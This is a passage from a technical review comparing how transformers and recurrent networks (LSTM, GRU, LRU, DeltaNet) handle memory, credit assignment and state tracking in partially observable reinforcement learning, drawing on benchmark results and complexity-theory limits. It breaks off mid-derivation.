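A higher score on a memory task does not always mean a better memory. In Active Match, finding the coloured cue earns no immediate reward, so an agent can fail because it forgot the colour or because it never learned to look for the cue. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) tested memory separately from credit assignment, the ability to work out which early action led to a later reward. Its transformers recalled a single fact over 1,500 steps, whereas its LSTMs had trouble at 250. But the transformers were no better at long-term credit assignment, and several later comparisons favour recurrent networks.

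### Memory length and credit assignment length

A memory length is the smallest number of recent steps that determines some quantity as well as the whole history does. Ni and colleagues apply this idea to four quantities:

- The reward memory length, $m_{\text{reward}}$, is the smallest $n$ for which the last $n$ steps predict the expected reward of an action as well as the full history does, whatever that history is.
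- The transition memory length, $m_{\text{transit}}$, is the same for predicting the next observation.
- The policy memory length, $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi)$, is the number of recent steps on which the policy's action depends, even if the policy receives more of the history as input.
- The value memory length, $l_{\text{value}}(\pi)$, is the number of recent steps that fix the expected return under that policy.

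The reward and transition lengths follow from the rules of the task, so a designer can often read them off. The policy length is harder to find because it requires knowing a good policy. The main theorem connects them. For an optimal policy $\pi^*$ that uses as little memory as possible,

$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \le l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}}).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because an agent can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value. If the last $n$ steps determine the values, they also determine the choice.

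For the right-hand inequality, Ni and colleagues write the value as a sum of expected future rewards, which depends on the rewards, the next observations and the policy's next actions. The next action comes one step later, so it reaches back only $l_{\text{mem}} - 1$ steps from the present. The value length is therefore at most the largest of $m_{\text{reward}}$, $m_{\text{transit}}$ and $l_{\text{mem}} - 1$. But $l_{\text{mem}} - 1$ cannot set this limit, because the policy length $l_{\text{mem}}$ would then have to be smaller than itself, so the value length is at most the larger of the two task lengths, $m_{\text{reward}}$ and $m_{\text{transit}}$.

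In a Markov decision process both task lengths are at most 1, which gives the familiar result that an agent without memory can be optimal. The bound can also be far too high, so a task with a long episode and an important first step may not test long memory. In Repeat First, a task from the POPGym benchmark, the agent earns a reward whenever its action repeats the first observation of the episode. The reward memory length is the whole episode, up to 831 steps. But an agent whose last action was correct can repeat it, so a memory of two steps is enough.

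For credit assignment, let $G_n(h,a)$ be the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows its policy. The credit assignment length of that history is

$$\min\{\, n : G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a') \text{ for every action } a' \text{ that is not greedy}\,\},$$

where $a^*$ is some greedy action, meaning one with the highest $Q$. In words, it is how many steps pass before a good action begins to earn more than a bad one. A policy's length is the worst case over the histories it visits, and a task's length is the smallest value among its optimal policies. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode of $T$ steps, the length is $T$.

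Ni and colleagues estimated the lengths of existing tasks by hand. Some of their estimates, together with the tasks that they built or extended themselves, are:

| Task | Longest episode (steps) | Memory an optimal policy needs | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | whole episode | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | whole episode | whole episode |
| Passive Visual Match | 1,030 | whole episode | at most 18 |
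| Active Visual Match | 600 | whole episode | whole episode |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | short | whole episode |
| Numpad | 500 | long | short |
| Repeat First | 831 | 2 | 1 |
| PyBullet robots, velocities hidden | 1,000 | 2 | short |

Active Match (in full, Active Visual Match) has served as the main example of a memory task, but it also demands long credit assignment. Numpad isolates memory better, so GTrXL's lead there is more informative.

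The definitions leave out how much an agent has to remember, so remembering one colour for 500 steps has the same memory length as remembering a building's floor plan for that long. The definitions also don't account for noisy observations.

### The T-Maze experiments

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it sees which of two goals is correct. It needs $T-1$ moves to reach the junction at the far end and turns towards a goal at step $T$. Choosing the correct goal earns a reward of 1. At every earlier step $t$, the agent loses $1/(T-1)$ if it has advanced fewer than $t$ cells. Because a wrong move lowers the reward immediately, the credit assignment length is 1.

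An agent without memory can learn to walk straight down the corridor, but it has to guess at the junction, so its expected return is 0.5, compared with 1 for an agent that remembers the goal. With $T = 250$, the agent sees the goal at step 1 and chooses 249 moves later.

In the Active T-Maze, the sign that shows the goal is one cell to the left of the start. The best policy is to move left, look at the sign, and then walk right to the junction. The first move earns no reward in either direction, and an agent that heads straight for the junction receives no penalty on the way. Only at step $T$ do the rewards differ, when an agent that looked can earn 1 and one that didn't can expect 0.5. A warehouse robot that could glance behind a shelf before driving on has the same problem, because looking brings no reward until the robot reaches the other end.

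Ni and colleagues trained some agents with an LSTM and others with a small version of GPT-2, an early transformer language model. Both kinds learned by off-policy Q-learning and received the entire episode as context. In the Passive T-Maze, the transformer agents solved every memory length from 50 to 1,500. The LSTM agents began to fail at 250, where their return fell below the 0.5 that a good memoryless policy gets. Each result is an average over ten runs.

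The comparison was fairer than GTrXL's against a single LSTM, but not fully matched. Ni and colleagues gave both networks a width of 128 and tried 1, 2 and 4 layers of each. One layer worked best for both in this maze. They don't report parameter counts, but a GPT-2 layer of the usual proportions and this width has about 197,000 weights, while an LSTM layer with their input sizes has about 90,000. Training at 1,500 steps took about six days for the transformer and four for the LSTM on the same type of graphics processor. Ni and colleagues mention no special starting values for the LSTM's gates, although Gu and colleagues had shown how much these matter over hundreds of steps. The experiment therefore shows a large advantage over an ordinary LSTM, but a better-initialised one might have remembered for longer.

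Transformers lost their long-range advantage when the sign was moved by one cell, as in the Active T-Maze. They did better than LSTMs there at lengths around 100, but both failed at 250. Ni and colleagues attribute the transformers' failure to credit assignment rather than memory, because the transformers solved the Passive maze at that length and reached the junction in the Active one.

This explanation is plausible, though the two abilities are hard to separate completely here. Looking at the sign helps only an agent that already remembers it at the junction, and the agent can learn to remember the sign only from episodes in which it happened to look. The discount factor may also have made it harder to learn to look. All the agents trained with $\gamma = 0.99$, which shrinks the advantage of looking, as estimated at the first step, from 0.5 to about 0.18 in a maze of 100 steps and to 0.04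 at 250. In the Passive maze, the reward comes right after the decisive choice, so discounting does not weaken it.

Transformers with 2 or 4 layers did much better than single-layer ones in the Active T-Maze up to a length of 100, but not at long range. Those with 4 layers did no better than those with 2, and extra LSTM layers made little difference.

### Tasks with images and simulated robots

Passive Visual Match adds images and a distraction to the simple task of remembering one fact in a bare corridor. The agent sees a colour at the start, collects apples for a while, and then has to walk to whichever of three squares has that colour, so guessing succeeds one time in three. At memory lengths above 120, Ni and colleagues' transformer agents chose correctly slightly more often than their LSTM agents, but the transformers' success rate stayed close to one third. About 30% of the LSTM runs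 at length 1,000 broke down numerically and were left out of the plots, so the true gap at that length may be larger.

The transformer that remembered a goal for 1,500 steps in the T-Maze hardly remembered a colour here. A long delay between action and reward cannot be the reason, because the credit assignment length is at most 18. Ni and colleagues point to the rewards, since a longer apple phase has more apples, which reduces the share of the return that depends on the colour.

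The transformer agents still earned much higher returns than the LSTM agents because they collected more apples. Comparing only the returns would have made the transformer's memory look better, so a test of memory has to measure the decision that depends on it.

Results in Key-to-Door, where the agent must pick up a key early to open a door at the end, resembled those in the Active T-Maze. The transformers outperformed the recurrent networks at lengths around 100, but both struggled at 250.

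Many control problems need only a short memory. In the PyBullet tasks, the agent controls a simulated robot and sees either its positions or its velocities. It can infer a missing velocity from two successive positions and estimate missing positions from recent velocities. Ni and colleagues trained transformer and LSTM agents on these tasks for 1.5 million steps, giving each network one layer and a context of 64 steps. The transformer agents learned more slowly than the LSTM agents on most of the tasks. Attention over a long history is of little use when the last few steps contain the information the agent needs, and the agent has to learn to ignore the rest.

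### Benchmarks that favour recurrent networks

*POPGym* (2023) covers a wider range of tasks, comparing 13 types of memory on 15 partially observable tasks, each with at least three levels of difficulty. The observations are short lists of numbers, and many agents finish training within two hours on one consumer graphics card. The GRU performed best, according to *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026). Ni and colleagues report that the GRU learned faster than the transformer when both used PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. They suggest this is because most POPGym tasks need only a fairly short memory.

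When Grigsby and colleagues trained a transformer off-policy, the ranking reversed on the tasks that depend most on recall, so task length cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Memory Gym*, Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023) wanted to find the point at which each type of memory fails. A fixed-length task can't reveal this once both agents solve it, so the team also built endless versions of their three tasks that get harder as long as the agent succeeds. In Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees a list of movement commands and must carry them out in order. In Mystery Path, it follows an invisible path and returns to the start whenever it steps off. In Searing Spotlights, it collects coins in the dark while avoiding spotlights. All three tasks use images, and both agents trained with PPO. The transformer was a Transformer-XL with the reordered normalisation from GTrXL.

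| Test | GRU | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Finite tasks, average completion | 83% | 56% |
| Finite tasks, with image reconstruction | 82% | 99% |
| Endless Mortar Mayhem, commands executed | 115 | 17 |
| Endless Mystery Path, tiles visited | 26 | 20 |
| Endless Searing Spotlights, coins collected | 23.9 | 6.7 |

Image reconstruction trains the network to reproduce the current image from the output of its memory. Adding this objective made the transformer outperform the recurrent network on the finite tasks, where it had previously done worse. In Searing Spotlights the agent, the coin and the exit are seldom visible, and Pleines and colleagues think the extra signal helps the part of the network that processes the images. That part also produces the vectors stored in memory, so the transformer's difficulty was at least partly in learning what to store.

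The difference in memory is smaller than the counts of 115 and 17 commands suggest. In the endless version, each round shows one new command, and the agent must then perform the whole list from the beginning. The count appears to include these repetitions, since a command takes about 24 steps and the GRU's episodes lasted a little over 3,000. An agent that executes 115 commands has completed 14 rounds ($1 + 2 + \dots + 14 = 105$) and fails on a list of 15. An agent that executes 17 fails on a list of 6.

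Pleines and colleagues also note that the agent can infer commands from its own earlier moves, which would remind it of every command in each round. If so, the GRU had to bridge only about 340 steps at a time rather than the full 3,000, while the transformer failed at a gap of about 125. The GRU still clearly did better. But 125 steps is well within the transformer's window of at least 256, so the model had direct access to the information it failed to use.

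Model size does not explain the result either. The GRU agent had 4.05 million parameters and the transformer 2.8 million, but a GRU agent cut down to 2.7 million still did far better. Giving the transformer more layers, wider layers and windows of up to 512 steps did not close the gap.

Changes to the training helped more. Pleines and colleagues let the learning rate fall less steeply, which raised the transformer from about 16 commands to 25. It reached 47 at best when they also marked the current time step in the query and trained it to predict the correct next position, which an agent would not normally know. This suggests that the transformer can do better than it did in the main comparison. They also suspect that the cached memory limits performance, because older versions of the network computed some of the vectors stored during a long episode, and these may no longer suit the current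 version. They did not test this. GTrXL's gates did not improve results on the finite tasks.

Each agent had five runs per task. The GRU also needed less computation, so its advantage would have been larger if both agents had trained for the same length of time.

### Telling poor memory from poor training

A low score on a memory task can have causes that have nothing to do with memory. To detect them, Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built Atari-like games in pairs. The two versions of a game follow the same rules, but one shows the full state and the other hides part of it. Running the same agent on both gives two measures:

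$$\text{Observability Gap} = J(\text{memory, full view}) - J(\text{memory, partial view})$$

$$\text{Memory Bias} = J(\text{memory, full view}) - J(\text{no memory, full view})$$

Here $J$ is the average return. A large Observability Gap means the agent fails to reconstruct what it cannot see. A negative Memory Bias means adding memory made the agent worse at a task that doesn't require it.

The easy version of BattleShip, a game of finding hidden ships, shows why this matters. It was played by an agent without memory, one with a transformer and one with an LRU, a linear recurrent network whose update multiplies the old state by fixed factors and adds the new input. With the full view, the agent without memory scored 0.70, the LRU agent 0.69 and the transformer agent 0.20. With the partial view, the LRU agent scored 0.67 and the transformer agent 0.13. The transformer agent's Observability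 Gap is only 0.07, and its Memory Bias is $-0.50$. It had not learned to play the game even when it could see everything, so we can infer almost nothing from the partial-view scores about how long it can remember.

Wang and colleagues tested seven types of memory with five runs each. Averaged over all the tasks, the Memory Bias was negative for every type. The LRU had the highest overall return, but they stress that they were not trying to find the best memory and that the ranking might change with other settings. They matched the models by the size of the recurrent state, and matching them by parameters or training time could have given a different order. The transformer had a further disadvantage because, unlike the recurrent networks, it carried no state from one round of training data to the next. Such controlled comparisons are rare, and Wang and colleagues name only two earlier studies,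 one of which is a 2025 suite of "memory-improvable" tasks by Tao and colleagues.

To see what the trained agents used their memory for, Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly each past observation affected the current value estimate. With the full view, only the latest observation should matter, but observations from the first two thirds of the episode had a considerable influence in every game and with every type of memory. They call this value smearing.

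Because of smearing, adding noise to a single image in CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a cart, could change the action an agent with an LRU chose 50 or even 100 steps later. Shuffling the first few observations of an episode also disturbed later decisions, including those of a transformer agent. A controller without memory recovers as soon as it receives a clean image, but the longer a controller's memory, the longer a single bad camera frame can affect its actions.

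### Recurrent networks that never learn

If training is often the obstacle, how much does a recurrent memory gain from it? Wang, He and Jin gave a GRU and an LRU random weights and kept those weights fixed. They trained only the layers around the recurrent units, including those that read the memory and choose the action.

This can work because each entry of an LRU's state shrinks by its own fixed factor at every step. As with an LSTM's forget gate, a factor close enough to 1 preserves a cue for hundreds of steps, whether or not it was trained. The later layers then need to learn which entries carry the cue. Researchers have long used this idea, called reservoir computing.

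The first test was MemoryChain, in which the agent sees one bit at the start and has to report it after a delay. Agents with a trained LRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 512 steps. Agents with a frozen LRU did so up to 256 steps, and agents with a GRU, trained or frozen, up to 128. Ni and colleagues had rejected a task of this kind for their own study because the agent's actions do not affect what it observes, which makes the task easier than the T-Maze.

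Frozen networks also did well on control tasks. On 18 POPGym settings, the frozen LRU scored 0.464 and the trained one 0.458, while the frozen GRU reached 89% of the trained GRU's score. On simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities, the frozen LRU reached 95% of the trained LRU's return, and the frozen GRU reached 92% of the trained GRU's. On four POPGym Arcade games, the frozen LRU scored 0.694 against 0.624 for the trained one, though with only five runs each.

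Each frozen agent had the same total size as its trained counterpart, but the share of its weights that remained trainable ranged from 30% for the GRU under Q-learning to 53% for the LRU under PPO. When Wang, He and Jin also froze the small layers that follow each recurrent unit, the LRU's POPGym score fell from 0.464 to 0.392.

These results make it less likely that the failure of Ni and colleagues' LSTM at 250 steps reflects a general limit of recurrent memory. An untrained LRU held one bit for 256 steps and a trained one for 512, although the task was easier. Beating an ordinary LSTM is therefore no longer enough to show that attention is needed. Wang, He and Jin did not test a transformer, and the transformer in POPGym Arcade learned too poorly to settle the question. A fair test would run a well-trained transformer and an LRU that use similar amounts of compute on the Passive T-Maze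 at 1,000 steps or more.

Holding a bit is also the kind of memory that suits a frozen network best, because the content never has to change. Wang, He and Jin cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting tasks, where each new observation can change what the agent has to remember.

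## What can attention not keep track of?

Most of the memory tests described so far require an agent to remember one fact until it needs it. Other tasks require it to keep updating what it remembers. Suppose a single button opens a warehouse gate when it is closed and closes it when it is open, and no light shows the gate's position. To tell whether the gate is open, a robot that has seen every press must work out whether the number of presses is odd or even, a problem known as parity. The answer depends on all the presses, so the robot cannot look it up at any one past step.

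If each button press switches a gate between open and closed, knowing the gate's position requires a simple form of state tracking, which means updating an estimate of a hidden state with each new observation. A recurrent network can do this with one bit that flips at every press. A transformer has no bit that it carries from step to step. Its attention can average over the stored steps to get the share with a press, but later layers then have to work out from that share whether the number of presses is odd. Over 1,000 steps, 500 presses give a share of 0.500 and 501 give 0.501, although the gate is in opposite positions in the two cases.

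*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses problems like this, along with two proofs and a set of experiments, to argue that transformers are poorly suited to POMDPs in general. The proofs are sound under their assumptions, but they explain less of the experimental results than the paper suggests.

### Turning a language into a POMDP

In theoretical computer science, a language is a set of strings. It is regular if a finite automaton can decide which strings belong to it. The automaton has a fixed number of states, updates its state after each symbol it reads, and accepts a string if it finishes in a designated accepting state. For example, the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s form a regular language, and its automaton needs only two states.

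Lu and colleagues turn any regular language into a POMDP as follows.

1. The hidden state consists of the automaton's state and the current symbol. The agent observes only the symbol.
2. At each step the environment draws the next symbol at random, and the automaton moves.
3. When an end marker appears, the agent answers "accept" or "reject" and earns a reward of 1 if it is right.

An optimal policy for this POMDP answers correctly for every string, so an architecture that fails to recognise some regular language also fails to solve some POMDP.

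Solving a POMDP here means finding the optimal policy, so an agent that fails only on rare, long strings has not solved it. If the two symbols and the end marker are equally likely, only about one episode in 25,000 reaches 25 symbols. An agent that guessed on all of those long strings would lose about 0.00002 of its average return, so training would hardly ever correct it.

### The limit from fixed depth

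The hardest regular languages need more than counting. One that Lu and colleagues use is equivalent to moving a token around five squares, numbered 0 to 4. The symbol 0 moves the token forward one square, or from square 4 back to square 0. The symbol 1 also moves it forward from squares 0, 1 and 2, but sends it from square 3 back to square 0 and leaves it in place on square 4. A string belongs to the language if the token ends on square 0, where it started.

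The order of the moves matters. From square 3, a 0 followed by a 1 takes the token to square 4, but a 1 followed by a 0 takes it to square 1. Combinations of the two moves can produce all 120 rearrangements of five objects, which form the group $S_5$, so following the token is like following five cups in a shell game.

There is a way to do this in parallel. One can combine neighbouring moves into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, which reduces 1,000 moves to a single rearrangement in 10 rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length. Complexity theorists use two classes of circuits to describe the difference between this and a fixed number of rounds:

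- **$\mathsf{NC}^1$** contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, using a polynomial number of simple gates with few inputs each.
- **$\mathsf{TC}^0$** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, again with a polynomial number of gates. These gates can take any number of inputs, and some of them output whether more than half of their inputs are true.

Every problem in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is also in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Most theorists believe the reverse is false, but nobody has proved it. Barrington's 1986 theorem shows that tracking $S_5$ is among the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, so a constant-depth solution for it would give one for every problem in the class.

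A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that constant-depth circuits in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ can simulate any transformer with $O(\log n)$-bit precision on a history of length $n$. Lu and colleagues combine these results to show that, if $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ, then for any number of layers and any polynomial limit on the width, there is a history length at which no such transformer can solve the POMDP built from one of these hardest languages.

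Adding layers can only postpone the failure. A recurrent network such as an LSTM avoids this limit because it performs one nonlinear update per step, so its computation gets deeper as the history gets longer.

### The limit from dilution

Parity is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so the depth theorem does not apply to the warehouse gate. For parity, Lu and colleagues rely on Hahn's 2020 lemma. Under this lemma, changing one past input out of $n$ changes a transformer's output at the last step by at most a constant divided by $n$, written $O(1/n)$.

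The lemma holds because softmax divides a total weight of 1 among all the stored steps. If the network weights are fixed and the inputs are bounded, the attention scores are bounded too, so the ratio between any two steps' attention weights has a maximum. Suppose the relevant step gets 1,000 times the attention weight of each other step. Its weight is then 0.91 among 100 steps, 0.50 among 1,000 and 0.09 among 10,000. Past a certain length, its influence shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

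The agent computes its action values or action probabilities from the transformer's output. Lu and colleagues assume that this computation is Lipschitz, meaning that its result changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Ordinary feedforward networks have this property. Under this assumption, if two histories differ only in one early press, the agent's values or probabilities for them get closer and closer as the histories get longer, even though the gate is in opposite positions. They therefore conclude that such an agent cannot solve parity for histories of every length.

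The dilution theorem covers far more than state tracking. It includes Even Pairs, a language in which the agent only has to check whether the first and last symbols are the same. This requires retrieving a single fact, much as in the T-Maze, where Ni and colleagues' transformers remembered a goal for 1,500 steps. The constant in the bound depends on the trained weights and can be very large. For example, a step whose attention score is 14 higher than every other step's gets over a million times the weight of any one of them, so it still has 0.99 of the total weight among 10,000 steps. The theorem rules out perfect memory at unlimited length, but it can't be used to predict whether an agent will forget within an hour of operation.

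### Ways around the limits

Both theorems are asymptotic: they concern what happens as histories grow without bound. The dilution theorem also has two escape routes.

One option is for the agent to act greedily, always picking the action with the highest estimated value. It then needs only the right ranking, however small the difference. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises parity at any length in this way. Its first attention layer computes the share of 1s, $k/n$, and its second tests whether position $k$ is even or odd.

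Lu and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which they say corresponds to a greedy policy based on $Q$-values. They trained the agents in their own parity experiments with deep Q-learning, which produces this kind of policy, so the theorem does not strictly apply to those agents. Even so, the exception may have little practical use. If the difference between two values shrinks like $1/n$, it is about 0.0001 after 10,000 steps, and a small error in the value estimates can reverse the choice.

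The other route is to let attention scores grow with the length of the history. If the relevant step's advantage grows with $\ln n$, the ratio by which attention favours it grows in proportion to $n$, so its weight stays roughly constant. The lemma then no longer applies, because it assumes limited scores.

Recent constructions for parity come closer to the transformers that people train. Chiang and Cholak's construction uses a position encoding that depends on the total input length, which an acting agent does not know in advance. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes that requirement with three layers, but every position must attend to all the others, which causal masking forbids. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer construction with ordinary softmax attention and causal masking. Its position encoding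 depends only on the position and grows no faster than a polynomial.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity, although two layers can. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of inputs that would each reverse the answer if changed, averaged over all strings. For parity it equals the input length $n$, because changing any input reverses the answer. For a one-layer transformer it grows at most about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so a single layer cannot depend on enough of its inputs at once.

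A transformer of fixed depth can therefore represent parity at every input length. These constructions do not show whether training finds the necessary weights.

It is also unclear how often agents face the hardest kind of tracking. Lu and colleagues knew of no benchmark with discrete states that requires it. They place most memory tests below $\mathsf{TC}^0$, since the agent only has to find a few past steps and apply simple logic to them. They consider Passive Visual Match and Memory Maze harder because the agent has to infer its position from its moves.

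However, it is easy to construct tracking problems that are hard for attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a study of language models, lists the shell game, some chess notations and tracking variables in program code. A warehouse robot would face such a problem if it had to know which of five identical crates held a hazardous substance while forklifts kept swapping them. The paper also describes state-based recall, which combines tracking with retrieval. For example, a robot might have to work out from its turns which aisle it is in, then recall what it last saw there.

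### Experiments with short strings

Lu and colleagues trained agents with an LSTM, an LRU and a small GPT-style transformer on three languages called Even Pairs, parity and the token game. The training strings had at most 25 symbols, and the tests of length extrapolation (working correctly on histories longer than those seen in training) used up to 32 more symbols. All three networks learned the shortest strings. On longer ones the LSTM generally did best, followed by the LRU and then the transformer. The transformer did well on Even Pairs and extrapolated better than the LRU on that language, but even there it failed at greater lengths.

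Making the transformer larger did not help much on the token game with 25 symbols. This result is better evidence that this transformer was hard to train on the problem than for the depth theorem, which Lu and colleagues take it to support. The theorem implies failure only at some length, which could be far beyond 25, and combining moves in pairs would handle 25 of them in five rounds.

They also compared the networks' internal states with the true state of the automaton. In the parity task, the transformer's internal state mostly reflected the current symbol until the end marker arrived. It seemed to process the history only then, instead of keeping a running count. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how cleanly the internal states grouped by true state. On parity, the score was 0.12 for the LRU, 0.10 for the LSTM and −0.03 for the transformer. This order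 fits their argument, but scores so close to zero show only weak grouping in any of the networks.

### What the robot scores can show

The most widely applicable results come from the PyBullet tasks, in which a simulated robot observes only its positions or only its velocities. Random actions score 0 and an expert policy scores 100. Each reported score is the average of five runs.

| Robot and what the agent sees | LRU | LSTM | Transformer |
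|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocities | 29.8 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Ant, positions | 81.2 | 5.7 | 38.2 |
| Cheetah, velocities | 96.8 | 98.1 | 69.3 |
| Cheetah, positions | 109.9 | 112.5 | 88.8 |
| Hopper, velocities | 94.1 | 82.5 | 13.5 |
| Hopper, positions | 147.9 | 184.1 | 23.8 |
| Walker, velocities | 61.7 | 12.2 | 22.3 |
| Walker, positions | 79.3 | 94.6 | 49.5 |
| Reported average | 88.2 | 74.6 | 39.3 |

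(The eight LRU scores actually average 87.6, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

The LRU beats the transformer on all eight tasks, but the LSTM does not. The paper's text claims that both do, although its own table shows the transformer ahead of the LSTM on both Ant tasks and on Walker with velocities. The LSTM's higher average also depends heavily on the Hopper robot. Without the two Hopper tasks, the averages are 76.5 for the LRU, 55.1 for the LSTM and 46.3 for the transformer. The evidence therefore favours the LRU over the transformer much more clearly than it favours recurrent networks in general.

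When Lu and colleagues gave the agents full observations, the average scores were similar, at 139.7 for the LRU, 140.3 for the LSTM and 135.0 for the transformer. The transformer could evidently learn to control these robots, so its earlier low scores came from the missing information. In a separate test without reinforcement learning, the networks had to estimate the robot's first or current state from recorded observations, and the transformer made the largest errors there too.

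The transformer's deficits are more likely to come from a small model (two layers, 64 units wide) learning this kind of estimate slowly than from the limits in the two theorems. Its largest deficit was on Hopper with positions visible, which needs only two steps of memory, and the context was only 64 steps, so a limit on very long histories cannot explain it. Slow learning also fits Ni and colleagues' results.

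In Lu and colleagues' tests of pure recall, the LRU did better than the transformer on Passive Visual Match, but only the transformer solved the longest Passive T-Maze they tried. The T-Maze result is some evidence that attention keeps an advantage in simple recall even over an LRU, though the networks were not tuned to use equal amounts of compute.

### Why the LRU learns over long spans

If the theorems don't explain the LRU's success, its design might. In the form given in *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023), one step is

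$$h_t = \lambda \odot h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = \mathrm{Re}[C h_t] + D x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ the hidden state and $y_t$ the output. $B$, $C$ and $D$ are learned matrices, and $\lambda$ is a vector of learned factors that stay the same at every step. The factors and the hidden state are complex numbers, so each multiplication shrinks an entry by the factor's size and rotates it by the factor's angle. Re takes the real part.

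In the LRU, an input's contribution after $k$ steps is its original contribution multiplied by $\lambda^k$, whatever inputs arrive in between. An LSTM's gates depend on every new input and have to stay close to 1 throughout to preserve that contribution. The error signal in the LRU is multiplied by the same constant factors as it travels back, so designers can set in advance how quickly it fades.

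Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, arrived at this design by changing an ordinary recurrent network one piece at a time:

- **Linear update.** They removed the nonlinear function from the update. Accuracy on ListOps, a test with nested operations on lists of numbers, rose from 43.9% with the usual tanh function to 50.4%. Feedforward layers between the recurrent ones still let the whole network compute nonlinear functions.
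- **Separate factors.** They replaced the matrix that mixes all entries of the hidden state with one complex factor per entry. Almost any linear update can take this form after a change of coordinates, so the network loses little.
- **Guaranteed stability.** They expressed each factor's size through an exponential that keeps it below 1. The state then cannot grow without bound, and training can safely start with factors very close to 1.
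- **Normalisation.** An entry with a factor of 0.999 adds up roughly the last 1,000 inputs. Orvieto and colleagues rescaled the inputs so that such entries do not become far larger than those that forget quickly.

Linearity also speeds up training. Two successive updates combine into one update of the same form, with the factor $\lambda^2$. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in parallel and process 1,000 steps in about 10 rounds, while an LSTM must process them in order.

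### What linear memory can track

The fixed factors that make the LRU easy to train also make it bad at tracking state. To follow the gate, a network should reverse the sign of a stored number when someone presses the button and leave the sign unchanged otherwise. An LRU with a factor of −1 reverses the sign at every step, so it tracks whether the number of steps, rather than the number of presses, is odd.

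*M²RNN* (2026) reports that a linear recurrent network cannot track $S_5$ if its update matrix does not depend on the input or acts on each entry separately. The network cannot even solve parity if all the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which it can stretch or shrink a vector) are positive. The LRU's matrix does not depend on the input and acts on each entry separately, so the LRU, like transformers, cannot handle the hardest languages. Lu and colleagues concede that the LRU has no theoretical guarantee on regular languages, and the LSTM learned parity clearly better than the LRU in their experiments.

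Other linear networks avoid these limits by making the update depend on the input. DeltaNet multiplies its state by the matrix $I - \beta k k^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the network computes the number $\beta$ and the unit vector $k$ from the current input. With $\beta = 2$ and $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, this matrix swaps two entries of the state, as the shell game requires. The original DeltaNet could not perform the swap because it limited $\beta$ to values from 0 to 1. Extending the range to 2 allows the eigenvalue −1 that a swap requires.

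Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, tested this on program traces that rearrange five variables and occasionally print some of their values. They trained three networks, each with 280 million parameters, on traces of 8 to 64 commands. The extended DeltaNet learned to track the variables in all five runs and kept tracking them on longer traces. The original DeltaNet and the transformer did not learn to track them reliably. The extended DeltaNet relied on the extended range of $\beta$ to do this. Its accuracy fell sharply when Siems and colleagues restricted $\beta$ again in one particular head, but did not change when they restricted it in any other head in that layer.

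They also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer with 0.6 billion parameters. It could follow simple swaps if the traces revealed part of the state very often, but its accuracy dropped as this information became less frequent. Frequent information about the state divides a long tracking problem into short ones, so an agent's sensors matter as much as its memory in this case. For example, a light showing the warehouse gate's position would remove the parity problem.

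Adding recurrence to a transformer can help too. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a recurrent variant identified the final arrangement of five objects after 256 swaps in 97.3% of cases. A plain transformer did so in 0.85% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. When each operation could be any rearrangement instead of a swap, every model scored near 1% after 256 operations, so the recurrent variant had not learned a general solution even for five objects.

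The networks in these tests were trained to predict states or text, with no agent choosing actions. The tests do show that the difficulty arises in practice as well as in theory, because a transformer fails on sequences of a few hundred operations that would fit easily in its context window.

### Tracking when the world is uncertain

In the tests above, the network's input specifies exactly which operation takes place. A robot usually lacks such exact information, because a wheel may slip or a sensor may be wrong, so it has to track a belief (a probability distribution over possible states) instead of a single known state.

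The rescaling step in Bayes' rule, which makes the probabilities sum to 1, is not linear. Siems and colleagues show that if a linear network tracks the belief in the natural way without rescaling, the stored numbers can shrink exponentially. If every observation has a probability of one half, the total falls to about $10^{-30}$ after 100 observations, and differences between states become too small to use. An older, nonlinear recurrent network can rescale at each step, so it can be better than a linear one for this kind of tracking.

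Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, identify conditions under which linear memory is good enough. They track logarithms of the belief. Let $w_k$ contain one number per state, from which a softmax recovers the probabilities. The exact update is

$$w_k = \log\big(T \exp(w_{k-1})\big) + \log(\text{likelihood of the new observation}),$$

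where $T$ contains the transition probabilities and the last term has one entry per state. The first term is generally nonlinear because $T$ mixes the probabilities of different states. But if each state leads with certainty to a different next state, $T$ only rearranges the entries. The logarithm and exponential then cancel, which leaves

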